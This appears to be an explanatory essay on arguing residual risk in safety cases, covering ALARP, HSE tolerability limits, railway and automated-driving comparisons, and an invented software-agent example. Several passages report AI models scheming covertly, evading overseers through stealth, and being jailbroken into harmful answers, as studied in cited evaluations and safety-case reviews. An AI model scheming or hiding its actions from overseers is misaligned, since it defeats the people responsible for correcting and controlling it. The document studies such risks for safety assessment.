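# Residual risk in safety cases: arguing that a system is acceptable when some harm will remain

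## What a safety case has to show when some harm will remain

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to start up a plant or release a product. A reviewer then looks for faults in the case, and a person or body with authority makes the decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and lists car making, health care and high-rise buildings among the fields that have adopted them since. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), now refer to safety cases in their safety policies.

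Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) write in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that safety assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport once meant following set design rules. Safety cases grew out of dissatisfaction with this approach after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics objected that the rules did little to make developers assess the safety of the whole system. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, because the reader presumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that the method works and some fear that it gives false assurance, although most practitioners consider it effective.

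Every safety case contains a claim, an argument and evidence. The claim is the conclusion the writer wants the reader to accept. The evidence may include test results, operating records and expert judgement, and the argument is the reasoning for why that evidence is enough to support the claim. Buhl and colleagues add the scope, meaning the system version, users and safeguards for which the argument holds. Test reports alone are not a safety case, because the reader would have to work out why the results make the system safe enough.

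### Harm, hazard and residual risk

Harm is injury or loss. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is one that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum et al., 2024), a study of automated driving, takes its definition of risk from Guide 51, a document for people who draft safety standards. The 2014 edition of Guide 51 (ISO/IEC, 2014) replaced the term "harmful event" with "hazardous event", which is more accurate because such an event can happen without causing harm.

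*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the terms with a playground. The climbing frame is a hazard, a child's fall from it is a hazardous event, and a broken arm is the harm. The builders can lower the frame, lay soft ground under it, round off the edges and put up signs asking parents to stay close. Some children will still fall. Residual risk is the risk that remains once such safeguards are in place. It concerns possible future harm, so the builders can estimate it before the playground opens.

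### Why the claim is "acceptably safe"

A builder cannot honestly claim that no child will ever break an arm on the frame. Feakins and colleagues make the same point about a nuclear plant, whose purpose means there is always some risk of a radiological spill, however small.

Standards bodies defined "safety" in relative terms decades ago. The first edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51 defined it as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", wording taken from a 1986 vocabulary. The *safety* entry in Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is nearly identical. Another IEC definition, for electrical energy storage, adds a note that people should define case by case which risks are not tolerable. Under all these definitions, "acceptably safe" means the same as "safe". Writers add "acceptably" for readers outside engineering, who take "safe" as a promise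 that nothing will go wrong. A writer who uses the term must also state the rule by which the remaining risk counts as acceptable.

The opposite mistake is to accept whatever risk remains because nobody can remove it. Van Lier and colleagues reject this reasoning for autonomous robots, whose conduct they argue can never completely match human values. Society may still be wrong to risk a failure that no one can rule out. Van Lier and colleagues accept the remaining risk only if the developers have limited it as far as reasonably possible, someone can justify it publicly, and the assessment stays open to revision. They return to playgrounds to show why revision is needed. As temperatures rise, children have burned themselves on the equipment, a danger that an earlier assessment could easily have left out.

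### Eliminate, reduce, then accept or refuse

Safety engineers treat hazards in a fixed order. They first try to eliminate the hazard, and if they cannot, they reduce the risk by making the harm less likely or less severe. Only then does anyone decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The order matters because acceptance takes the least effort and is the most tempting step to take early.

Feakins and colleagues apply it to a model that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model gets this ability from training data that includes the relevant science, and the data is too vast for developers to remove all of that science, so they cannot fully eliminate the hazard. The developer then uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Users still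 find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that draw out harmful answers, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. Some harmful requests will still get through, and someone has to decide whether to accept that remaining risk.

A safeguard can also bring a risk of its own. RLHF may make a model more sycophantic, meaning readier to flatter users and agree with them, and Feakins and colleagues give this as a risk that a developer might knowingly take on. Salem and colleagues reproduce a general account of the same effect by Fowler, a critic of transport safety standards:

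residual risk = lowest achievable risk + risk from safeguards that fail to act + risk from safeguards that act wrongly

The lowest achievable risk is what would remain if every safeguard worked perfectly. Residual risk also includes the risk from safeguards that fail, as when a filter crashes and lets a weapons question through, and the risk that safeguards create, as when a filter blocks a doctor's urgent question about nerve-agent poisoning.

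OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, used deliberative alignment to cut scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues, who cite this work, suggest that the remaining scheming may fall under the residual risk that the developer accepts. But "under 1%" is a rate of behaviour in tests. Before anyone can accept the remaining risk, the developer has to say how many opportunities to scheme the model will have in a year of use, and what harm follows when it does scheme.

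The later a team starts its safety case, the less of the order it can use. A team that begins just before release can no longer change the training data, so its argument has to start at reduction. This is a large part of Feakins and colleagues' criticism of the safety cases that AI researchers have sketched so far, which mostly rely on the behaviour of a finished model. Feakins and colleagues write that makers of aircraft engines argue from engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing as only one part of the argument.

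The remaining risk then goes to the risk owner, which ISO defines as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk" (quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner* entry). The owner can accept the risk, reduce it further (in Britain, until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP), or keep the system out of use. Feakins and colleagues also have regulators, users and developers deciding how much residual risk to tolerate, which seems to conflict with having a single owner. Both can be true if the wider group sets the limit and the owner applies it to a particular system. An owner who does both can accept a risk that falls entirely on other people, and van Lier and colleagues warn of this for workers and vulnerable users.

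### How large, how acceptable, how sure

Disputes over residual risk often mix up three questions: how large the risk is, whether a risk of that size is acceptable, and how sure anyone is of its size.

Suppose a town will tolerate five broken arms a year at its playground, and two inspectors each predict three. One used ten years of hospital records from similar playgrounds, and the other walked round the site once. Both predictions are below the town's limit by the same amount, but the first deserves more confidence. A councillor who sees only the number three would not know that.

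Salem and colleagues separate risk analysis, which identifies hazards and estimates the risk, from risk evaluation, which compares the estimate with an accepted level. They fault ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, for blurring the two. Under that standard, an engineer grades a hazardous event by the severity of the harm, how often the car is in the situation, and how well the people involved could control the event. These grades determine an "integrity level" and the safety measures that go with it, so the engineer never has to write down the risk itself or the limit it must meet. This approach worked for conventional cars because best practice was generally accepted and the human driver served as a benchmark. Automated driving does not yet have such settled practice, and AI agents are even further from it.

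Whether a residual risk is acceptable depends on more than its size. Van Lier and colleagues observe that an irreversible catastrophe is not acceptable just because it is unlikely, while people may tolerate a fairly frequent failure if its effects stay contained and are easy to repair.

Writers of safety cases most easily leave out how much confidence their evidence justifies. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that case that took about four person-months. One part of the case rests on tests of stealth, the ability to act without overseers noticing. The reviewers judged that these tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level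 stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real deployment. They had less confidence in the second claim because it went further beyond the same test results.

The reviewers also noticed that the abstract of DeepMind's paper describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, whereas the argument's top-level claim uses an unqualified "could not". The line that a decision-maker is most likely to read therefore omitted the authors' degree of confidence.

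### Wording a claim that someone can judge

That headline claim holds that the model, in its deployment, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it pursued goals its developer did not intend. Barrett and colleagues found that they could not review the claim as written. It gave no threshold for severe harm. The "AI model" could mean the model alone or the model with its tools, memory and guardrails. The deployment was "internal", which could mean within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. DeepMind expected the case to hold for immediate successors within four months, but did not tie that period to any measurable condition. It also had commercial reasons to develop some of the abilities that the case relied on the model lacking, such as awareness of its own situation.

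To proceed, the reviewers had to supply their own threshold for severe harm: more than $1 billion of losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind researchers had explained in another paper that they left the threshold open because society, not the company, should decide which harms are severe. That is a fair answer about who should decide, but it doesn't give a reviewer a threshold to assess the case against. Barrett and colleagues reply that until society agrees, the developer must state what scale of harm its case covers. Stating a threshold also gives the public something definite to object to. In fairness to DeepMind, the reviewers could not tell whether the case had informed a release decision or was only research.

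"Catastrophic" is no clearer than "severe" without a number. Barrett and colleagues report that New York's RAISE Act sets the threshold at death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. Clymer and colleagues, as quoted by Feakins and colleagues, set it at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. Buhl and colleagues give tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars as an example. Two developers could therefore both deny any catastrophic risk while using casualty thresholds that differ by a factor of 200 or more. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a later safety case, for a company named RobotCorp, that borrows part of DeepMind's argument but replaces "severe harm" with a quantified threshold.

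A safety case that relies on a number also has to make clear what the number measures. A sample claim in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a new system a risk score of 0.18, compares it with an approved threshold of 0.25, and concludes that the system is acceptable for deployment. As worded, the claim doesn't specify a harm, a period or an amount of use, so a critic can't test it. Buhl and colleagues offer a better example. Their sample objective treats a risk as unacceptable if the system has an annual probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. A reader can dispute that figure and ask for relevant evidence.

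A safety case can make an exact claim about the remaining harm even when the argument for it is qualitative. Most arguments about AI misalignment are qualitative, as Feakins and colleagues note, and safety engineers accept qualitative arguments too. The claim can still state who may be harmed, how badly, over what period, at what scale of use and against what baseline.

### An invented example: a software agent

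The following example is an invention, with round numbers for easy arithmetic. A company sells a software agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its customers' computers by running programs, editing files and sending messages. The agent does 10 million tasks a year, and its safety case has to deal with two hazards:

- Hazard A is that the agent destroys or leaks a customer's data without authority. The average loss is $50,000 per event, and the company has set a limit of 10 events a year.
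- Hazard B is that attackers use the agent to cause a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. These figures are close to those in the RAISE Act.

Suppose the first draft of the claim for hazard A is that the agent will destroy or leak data in no more than one task in a million. That sounds remote until someone multiplies it by the amount of use:

10,000,000 tasks a year × 1/1,000,000 events per task = 10 events a year

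The agent would be exactly at its limit, and customers would lose about $500,000 a year in total. At 10,000 tasks a year, the same agent would cause one event a century, and at 100 million tasks a year, it would cause about two a week. Yearly harm can therefore grow with sales even if the rate per task stays fixed. The rate may also rise if new customers give the agent riskier tasks or wider permissions.

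The limit of ten a year in the example applies to the average, and the claim should make that clear. If the events occur independently, an agent with a true average of 10 will cause more than 10 in roughly 42% of years. A company that wanted to promise no more than 10 events in 95% of years would need to bring the average down to about 6.2.

The company needs to choose the baseline with the same care, because people doing these tasks by hand would lose some data too. It could count every event that the agent causes, or only the marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to what would exist without it. The same agent can look dangerous by the first measure and harmless by the second. The limit of 10 covers every event that the agent causes. For hazard B, the comparison is harder to avoid because attackers have other tools, so the claim has to state what risk the agent adds beyond those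 tools.

The average loss also does not show who bears it. A large firm with backups may lose an afternoon's work, while a small one may permanently lose its only records. Van Lier and colleagues want severity assessments to cover how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are and whether the damage is reversible, so the evidence for the $50,000 figure should show the spread of losses as well as the mean.

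The claim for hazard A might read: "While this version of the agent, with its present tools and permissions, does no more than 10 million tasks a year, it will destroy or leak customers' data without authority no more than 10 times a year on average, counting every event it causes, with an average loss to the customer of $50,000 per event." The company can compare this claim with its incident records. The claim also sets the conditions under which it holds, so it would no longer cover the agent at 20 million tasks a year, even if the code were unchanged.

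Hazard B needs a different kind of claim, a probability per year like the one in the sample objective from Buhl and colleagues, because a single event is already a catastrophe. Meeting the limit for A also doesn't show that the risk from B is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that AI developers' frameworks mostly accept risks one at a time and often have no explicit rules for judging them together. Barrett and colleagues write that other safety-critical industries expect a summary comparing the risk remaining from each hazard with its target, and they found none in the DeepMind case. For the software agent, that summary would so far show a limit but no estimate for A, and neither for B.

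## Setting a limit and reducing risk below it

Suppose the company's engineers estimate that the agent now destroys or leaks data 10 times a year. That meets the limit for hazard A, but a customer could still ask why the company did not aim for two, and meeting the limit does not justify stopping at 10. British safety practice requires a duty holder, the person or organisation that creates a risk, to bring the risk below a limit and then keep reducing it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This is the point at which the expense and effort of any further reduction would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

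### Three regions of risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, first worked out this approach for nuclear power. As HSE recounts, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in his 1986 report on the proposed Sizewell B reactor that it publish guidelines on tolerable risk, because the public had too little information to understand how nuclear regulation worked. HSE published them in 1988, and HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the framework to workplace hazards in general. It has three regions:

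- In the unacceptable region, the risk is too high whatever the benefits. The duty holder must change the activity to reduce the risk or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue.
- In the tolerable region, people put up with the risk for the sake of benefits such as jobs or electricity. They do so on the understanding that someone has assessed the risk properly, keeps it ALARP and reviews it from time to time.
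- In the broadly acceptable region, the risk is about as small as those that people ignore in daily life. The regulator doesn't usually ask for more, although the duty holder must still take any further measure that is reasonably practicable.

HSE says that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable". Society as a whole may be willing to live with a risk that some of the people exposed to it would refuse.

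The regions combine three older ways of judging risk, each of which HSE considers inadequate alone. A fixed limit for every individual treats people equally, but often leads to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits avoids that problem, but sets no limit on the risk one person may have to bear. Requiring the best available technology ignores cost, so a furniture maker might have to keep its workshop as clean as a medicines factory. In the combined framework, the individual limit applies in the top region and cost-benefit weighing applies in most of the range below it.

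### The figures and their justification

HSE expresses its limits as one person's chance of being killed by the activity in a year. The boundary of the unacceptable region is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. The boundary of the broadly acceptable region is 1 in a million for both groups. (Accidents that could kill many people at once have a separate criterion.)

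A worker exposed to risk at the limit for 40 years would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job. HSE took this limit from the nuclear guidelines, which described it as just tolerable for a large group of workers over much of their working lives. It reflects international agreements and the activities that are hardest to control. HSE says that its upper limits "rarely bite" because most British industries were already far below the limit for workers. In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work.

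It justifies the lower boundary by comparison with everyday risks. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's risk of dying from any cause is about 1 in 100 a year, and an extra risk of one in a million a year raises that risk by 0.01%. Most people accept the risks of using gas or electricity and travelling by air, which are about this size or larger.

HSE recognises that the total risk to a population may be unacceptable even when the average individual risk is low. If 100 million people used a product that carried a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, about 100 of them would die from it each year. HSE also looks at who bears the risk. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from gas incidents in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is below the lower boundary. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, who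 were often young, at greater risk.

For this reason, HSE assesses the risk to a hypothetical person with a defined exposure, such as a child who is always in the house nearest to the site. This also prevents an employer from meeting a limit on each worker's risk by replacing the workforce every few months instead of making the work safer. For the software agent, the equivalent might be a small firm without backups that uses the agent every day.

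These figures are still current, as HSE says that the framework has not changed and that it still relies on it. In a notice updated in June 2025, HSE added that it was moving the framework to web pages without intending to change its principles, and that it was reviewing its separate ALARP guidelines for inspectors. The figures are guidelines for the regulator's own decisions, and HSE does not offer the framework as guidance for duty holders. Industry nevertheless uses the 2001 document widely to set its own boundaries, according to Burnup and Smith, two risk consultants. A company that borrows the figures should explain why they suit its activity. They cover only deaths, so the company has to justify the agent's limit of 10 data losses a year by other means.

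### *Edwards* and gross disproportion

The duty to reduce a risk until it is ALARP is older than the three regions. HSE traces its meaning to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. Edwards died when the supports of a mine roadway gave way. According to a law blog's entry on the case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2010), the Board argued that shoring up every roadway in its mines would cost too much. Only some roadways needed it, so the Board had weighed the wrong cost.

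Lord Justice Asquith held that the mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner can omit a safety measure and still meet its duty only if it can show "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less the cost should count. HSE quotes both judges in its guidance to inspectors.

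This differs from plain cost-benefit analysis, as HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains. The usual rule is to adopt a measure only if its benefits outweigh its costs. Under ALARP, the duty holder must adopt the measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit:

plain cost-benefit analysis: adopt if cost < benefit

ALARP: adopt unless cost > benefit × disproportion factor

The burden of proof moves as well, because the duty holder has to show that the measure is not worth taking.

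In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. There is no formula for cases between these extremes. HSE reports that its nuclear inspectors start from the ratios of cost to benefit that it proposed at the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

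To apply a factor to deaths, an analyst needs a money value for preventing a death. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million, and twice that for deaths from cancer. The £1 million figure is based on what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, not on the price of a particular person's life. An average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, so 100,000 such people would together pay £1 million to prevent one expected death.

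The legal basis for "gross" disproportion is open to dispute. *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in the trade magazine SHP, notes that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and came before the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Lord Jauncey considered that Act in *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories*, a House of Lords case reported in 1990. His passage on weighing the likelihood of a risk against the means of eliminating it, including the cost, does not mention gross disproportion. A post in *Edwards vs National Coal Board 1949*, a thread on an online forum for safety practitioners, says that the House of Lords had already dropped "grossly" in *Marshall v Gotham* in 1954, though a forum post is weak authority on a point of law. HSE concedes that the courts have given little guidance and that they have the final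 word.

The bias towards safety also has a practical reason: estimates of risk are imprecise, and if an estimate is too low, it is usually the people exposed to the hazard who suffer. HSE argues that giving more weight to safety as the risk rises partly compensates for this. That reasoning applies equally to companies that adopt ALARP voluntarily and those legally required to.

### The calculation for hazard A

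The software company is in the voluntary position as far as hazard A is concerned, because the 1974 Act covers health, safety and welfare rather than lost data. Its engineers propose a confirmation step, in which the agent asks the customer for approval before it changes or sends any data. They expect this to cut the number of events from 10 a year to 2, at a cost of $1 million a year:

benefit = 8 events avoided × $50,000 = $400,000 a year

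cost ÷ benefit = $1,000,000 ÷ $400,000 = 2.5

The step fails a plain cost-benefit test, since it would cost $2.50 for each dollar that customers save. With a disproportion factor of 3, the company would have to spend up to $1.2 million for the same benefit, so it must add the step. With a factor of 2, the limit would be $800,000, and the company could refuse.

The company therefore has to defend its choice of factor. Hazard A is right at its limit, which on Tucker's reasoning calls for a factor near the top of the range. But HSE's factors are for deaths and injuries, and most data loss is less serious. A factor of 3 is a reasonable compromise, but the safety case should present it as a judgement.

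The result is also sensitive to the estimates. If the average loss were less than about $41,700, or if the step left four events a year instead of two, the cost would exceed three times the benefit. HSE wants duty holders to test their figures in this way, especially when they use cost-benefit analysis to reject a measure.

The engineers should also compare the step with other options. Suppose they find a cheaper version and a stricter safeguard:

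| Option | Cost a year | Events left a year | Saving a year | Cost ÷ saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only before deleting files or sending data outside the firm | $250,000 | 4 | $300,000 | 0.8 |
| Ask before any change or transfer of data (the proposed step) | $1 million | 2 | $400,000 | 2.5 |
| Have staff check every task before the agent acts | $10 million | 1 | $450,000 | 22 |

The staff check fails even with a factor of 10. An economist would probably choose the cheapest option, because moving from it to the proposed step costs another $750,000 and saves only another $100,000, a ratio of 7.5. HSE instead compares each option with the present situation and requires the one that leaves the lowest risk without a grossly disproportionate cost. With a factor of 3, that is the proposed step.

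The starting point can thus matter as much as the factor. A company could exploit this by installing the cheap version in January and then rejecting the proposed step in March, because the "present situation" would by then be four events a year. HSE says it cannot accept a less protective option merely because it is much cheaper, so a reviewer should compare all the options with the agent as it was before any of them. If the company had justified a factor of 2, it could refuse the proposed step but would still have to install the cheap version, which saves more than it costs.

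Once the proposed step is in place, customers can expect to lose $100,000 a year from the two remaining events. Even a measure that prevented both would be required only if it cost $300,000 a year or less. The company should repeat the calculation when a cheaper measure appears or when it finds from its records that the estimates were wrong.

### What an ALARP argument must contain

The calculation is only one part of the argument. HSE says that a cost-benefit analysis cannot be the sole basis for an ALARP decision and cannot be used to undercut existing good practice. The top claim would be that the risk from hazard A is as low as reasonably practicable, and the safety case could support it with five sub-claims:

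- The estimated risk is below the limit.
- The design meets all relevant good practice.
- The team has identified the practicable options for reducing the risk further.
- Each option that the team rejected would cost grossly more than it gains.
- The measures that the team adopted are in place and work.

Duty holders must at least meet good practice, which HSE defines as the standards it has recognised as satisfying the law in a particular kind of case. These standards may come from official codes, standards bodies or trade associations, and HSE reaches its view through discussion with employers, unions and others. Duty holders may use different measures only if they show that those measures control the risk at least as well. Good practice applies however brief the exposure. If it requires a guard on a machine, the guard must be in place even when the machine runs for only five minutes. If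 a recognised standard required a backup before any automated deletion, the software company would have to provide the backup before it calculated anything else.

The evidence for the list of options should show how the team drew it up. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning. Their hazard-analysis template includes a claim that the analysis has identified all potential controls. They also use "side claims", which explain why a set of sub-claims is enough to support the claim above it. In an ALARP argument, a side claim might explain why the list is unlikely to have missed a better option, for example because outside engineers added to it and the team checked it against past incidents.

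The case for rejecting an option depends heavily on which costs count. HSE allows the duty holder to count the costs of installing, running and maintaining a measure, and any production lost as a direct result, but the duty holder must subtract the savings that the measure brings. It cannot argue that it is unable to afford the measure, because a poorer company could then impose more risk than a richer one. The analyst spreads any cost that falls in the first year over the period of the analysis before comparing it with the yearly benefit.

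HSE also has a rule for safeguards that introduce a new risk. The duty holder must reduce that risk too, and should not install the safeguard if it creates more risk than it prevents. For example, scaffold fans protect passers-by from falling objects, but the scaffolders who put them up could fall. The agent's confirmation step is unlikely to injure anyone, but customers who see dozens of requests a day may start approving them without reading them. The safety case needs evidence of how real customers respond, because the estimate of two events a year depends on it.

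### How ALARP arguments fail

The easiest mistake to overlook is leaving an option off the list. If the software company had listed only the staff check, it could have correctly rejected that check and then wrongly claimed that the risk was ALARP at 10 events a year. Some safeguards also cost more when a team starts late. HSE accepts that adding a measure to an old plant costs more than designing it into a new one, so an old plant may lawfully carry a higher risk. A company that waits until after launch to consider a safeguard shouldn't get the same allowance without explaining the delay.

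A duty holder can also inflate the costs, as the Coal Board did by costing every roadway. Suppose $300,000 of the confirmation step's $1 million would pay for a new interface that the company wanted anyway. The step then costs $700,000 and the ratio is 1.75, so even a factor of 2 would require it. HSE excludes the extra cost of a "deluxe" measure where a standard one would be enough. It also expects operators to fit new measures during planned maintenance if that avoids a special shutdown. Similarly, a software company could often wait for its next scheduled release.

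Another mistake is to treat the limit as a target. A company that stops reducing risk at 10 events a year has done only enough to leave the unacceptable region. Later improvements may not reduce the harm either. If better training halved the agent's error rate, hazard A would fall to five events a year, but if the company then doubled the agent's workload, it would return to 10. Customers would get more work done for the same harm, which may be worthwhile, but the company would need to argue for it openly. HSE expects duty holders to reduce a risk to the bottom of the tolerable region or below it, as far as is reasonably practicable.

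Finally, a duty holder may claim that a risk is ALARP when it is still unacceptable. Suppose the company learned from new records that the agent was causing 20 events a year, and no affordable measure would reduce that below 12. The company could truthfully say that it had done everything reasonably practicable, but above the limit the cost of further reduction is no defence. The company would have to limit the agent's permissions or workload, or withdraw the agent. British potteries once had a similar problem with glazes made from raw lead compounds, which poisoned unacceptable numbers of workers. The industry developed glazes that released much less lead, and the law then banned the older kind.

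### Is the test too vague?

Critics can object that ALARP leaves too much to the duty holder, who estimates the risk, lists the options, works out the costs and proposes the disproportion factor. Each step allows some discretion, and the duty holder gains if every judgement favours doing less. HSE admits it has no algorithm for deciding when a disproportion is gross. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that become a bureaucratic exercise in confirming what the organisation had already decided, and a vague test makes such a case easier to write.

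HSE defends the test's vagueness as necessary for flexibility. A detailed rule would tell every company what to install, including companies that could find something better. Because the presumption favours each measure, an unclear case should also count against the duty holder. Good practice settles most decisions without the vague part of the test. HSE also tells its staff that ALARP does not oblige a company to take every conceivable precaution or to match the strictest firm in its industry.

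The burden of proof works well where a competent regulator checks the duty holder's argument. HSE judges a proposed design partly from its own knowledge of other possible designs, so it is likely to notice a missing option, and it can reject a safety case or stop the work. Without such a reviewer, the burden of proof has little effect, because the duty holder also decides whether its own argument is good enough. A company that uses ALARP voluntarily can partly compensate by publishing its options and costs, or by giving them to an outside reviewer who is free to add to the list.

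### Where good practice is not settled

The test is harder to apply to AI because there is less good practice to rely on. Existing law applies to some extent. HSE (2026) recorded in its January board minutes that duty holders must identify and manage workplace risks from their use of AI. HSE also says it is still developing its regulatory approach to AI and working with standards bodies on benchmarks for how AI interacts with machinery.

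For a new technology, HSE tells duty holders to follow existing good practice where it applies, then to ask what more they could do and weigh each further measure from "first principles". They can do much of this by judgement, without a full cost-benefit analysis. Even though an agent that can delete files is new, the software company could start with existing measures such as backups and limited permissions.

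Someone has to judge which AI development practices are good enough to fill the gap, and revise that judgement as the technology changes. Adopting whatever developers now do would be a mistake, since HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may fall short of good practice. The most cautious developer's practice doesn't automatically set the standard for everyone else either.

Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal by some AI safety researchers to turn the arguments in safety cases into hard standards, because fixed rules would lose the flexibility that is the main reason for using safety cases. British practice suggests that standards and safety cases can work together if the standards allow for alternatives and change. The law requires laboratories working with genetically modified micro-organisms to apply general principles of good microbiological practice, and HSE expects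 them to keep that practice up to date with the science. AI regulators could similarly require developers to limit an agent's permissions without specifying the software that does it.

Even if practice were settled, the ALARP calculation would not work for every hazard. It suits hazard A, because the events are frequent enough to count and the loss from each is modest. For hazard B, suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 billion and a safeguard would remove the risk completely. The safeguard is worth $1,000 a year if the yearly probability of catastrophe is one in a million, but $1 million a year if it is one in a thousand. When experts disagree by that much, choosing a disproportion factor of 3 or 10 will not settle whether the safeguard should be required.

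When the likelihood of an event is very uncertain, HSE focuses on the consequences and, at the extreme, assumes that the event will happen. This is suitably cautious, but it removes probability from the calculation. Almost any safeguard costing less than $1 billion would then seem worth buying, so the company would still not know when it had done enough about hazard B.

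## Comparing with existing risks and weighing benefits

The company itself chose the limit of 10 events a year for hazard A, and nobody has yet chosen a limit for hazard B. A developer can avoid relying on such limits by arguing that a new system is no worse than what people already use, or that its benefits are worth the harm. Engineers have worked out rules for comparing new systems with existing ones on railways and roads, and makers of medical devices have rules for weighing benefits.

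### How railways compare old and new

GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good") is a French railway rule that requires the total risk of a new transport system to be no greater than that of an equivalent system already in service. The rule therefore has no fixed limit. Suppose an existing metro line has two deaths for every 100 million passenger journeys. A new line with 150 million journeys a year would meet GAMAB if it averaged no more than three deaths a year. "Overall" means that designers can trade hazards against each other, so the new line could have more falls from platforms if it had fewer collisions.

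MEM, or "minimum endogenous mortality", is a German rule that does produce a figure. It starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children aged 5 to 15 in developed countries, which the European railway standard EN 50126 gives as 2 in 10,000 a year. A new system may add at most 5% of that rate, on the assumption that a person faces risks from about 20 technical systems at once:

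2/10,000 ÷ 20 = 1/100,000 deaths per person per year

This limit of 1 in 100,000 a year lies between HSE's two boundaries for the public, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. A line with a million regular users could have 10 deaths a year and still comply. The figure of 20 is a rough assumption, but it allows for the other risks in a person's life, which a comparison with a single older system does not.

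European Union law also allows comparison. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) describes the method that railway companies must follow when they change part of the system. They can show that a risk is acceptable by following codes of practice, by comparing the change with a similar existing system, or by estimating the risk explicitly. Station platforms suit comparison well, since builders have made them in much the same way for over 170 years. But the whole method is based on the premise that the present situation is safe. An engineer with a completely new system has nothing similar to compare it with, and van Veen warns that most of the data in an explicit estimate would then be educated guesses.

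A European Commission decision on railway safety targets limits how far improvements in one place can make up for losses elsewhere. Its stated aim is to keep safety performance from falling in any member state, so a better European average would not be enough.

### Positive risk balance on the roads

In 2017 a German government ethics commission applied a similar rule to automated vehicles. It held that licensing them is unjustifiable unless they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks. If they meet that condition, the risks that engineers cannot remove may be acceptable. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, report that the German car industry has since made positive risk balance its main guide to acceptable safety. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety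 and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), both the UN and EU regulations on automated driving use human performance as the baseline, but only the EU regulation ties that baseline to the conditions in which the particular vehicle will drive.

There is less agreement on how much safer the vehicle must be. Koopman and Widen cite a report that popularised the idea that being 10% safer is enough to justify deployment. They also cite a study by Liu and colleagues, which found that a vehicle four to five times as safe as a human driver might be tolerable, while a broadly acceptable risk would require a hundredfold improvement.

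Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, compares its cars' crashes with those expected of human drivers. Its *Safety Impact* page covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had about 180, or 82% fewer. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

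**Matching the baseline.** Koopman and Widen imagine a mismatched comparison between a new automated car on empty city streets in fine weather and average drivers, whose cars are 12 years old and who sometimes drive in snow or drunk. Waymo avoids much of this problem by limiting its human baseline to passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where it operates, and by giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Location matters because human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix but 6.71 in San Francisco. The average for all Waymo's cities is 3.77, so a driverless taxi with a rate of 3 in Phoenix would look 20% better than average while being 54% worse than local drivers.

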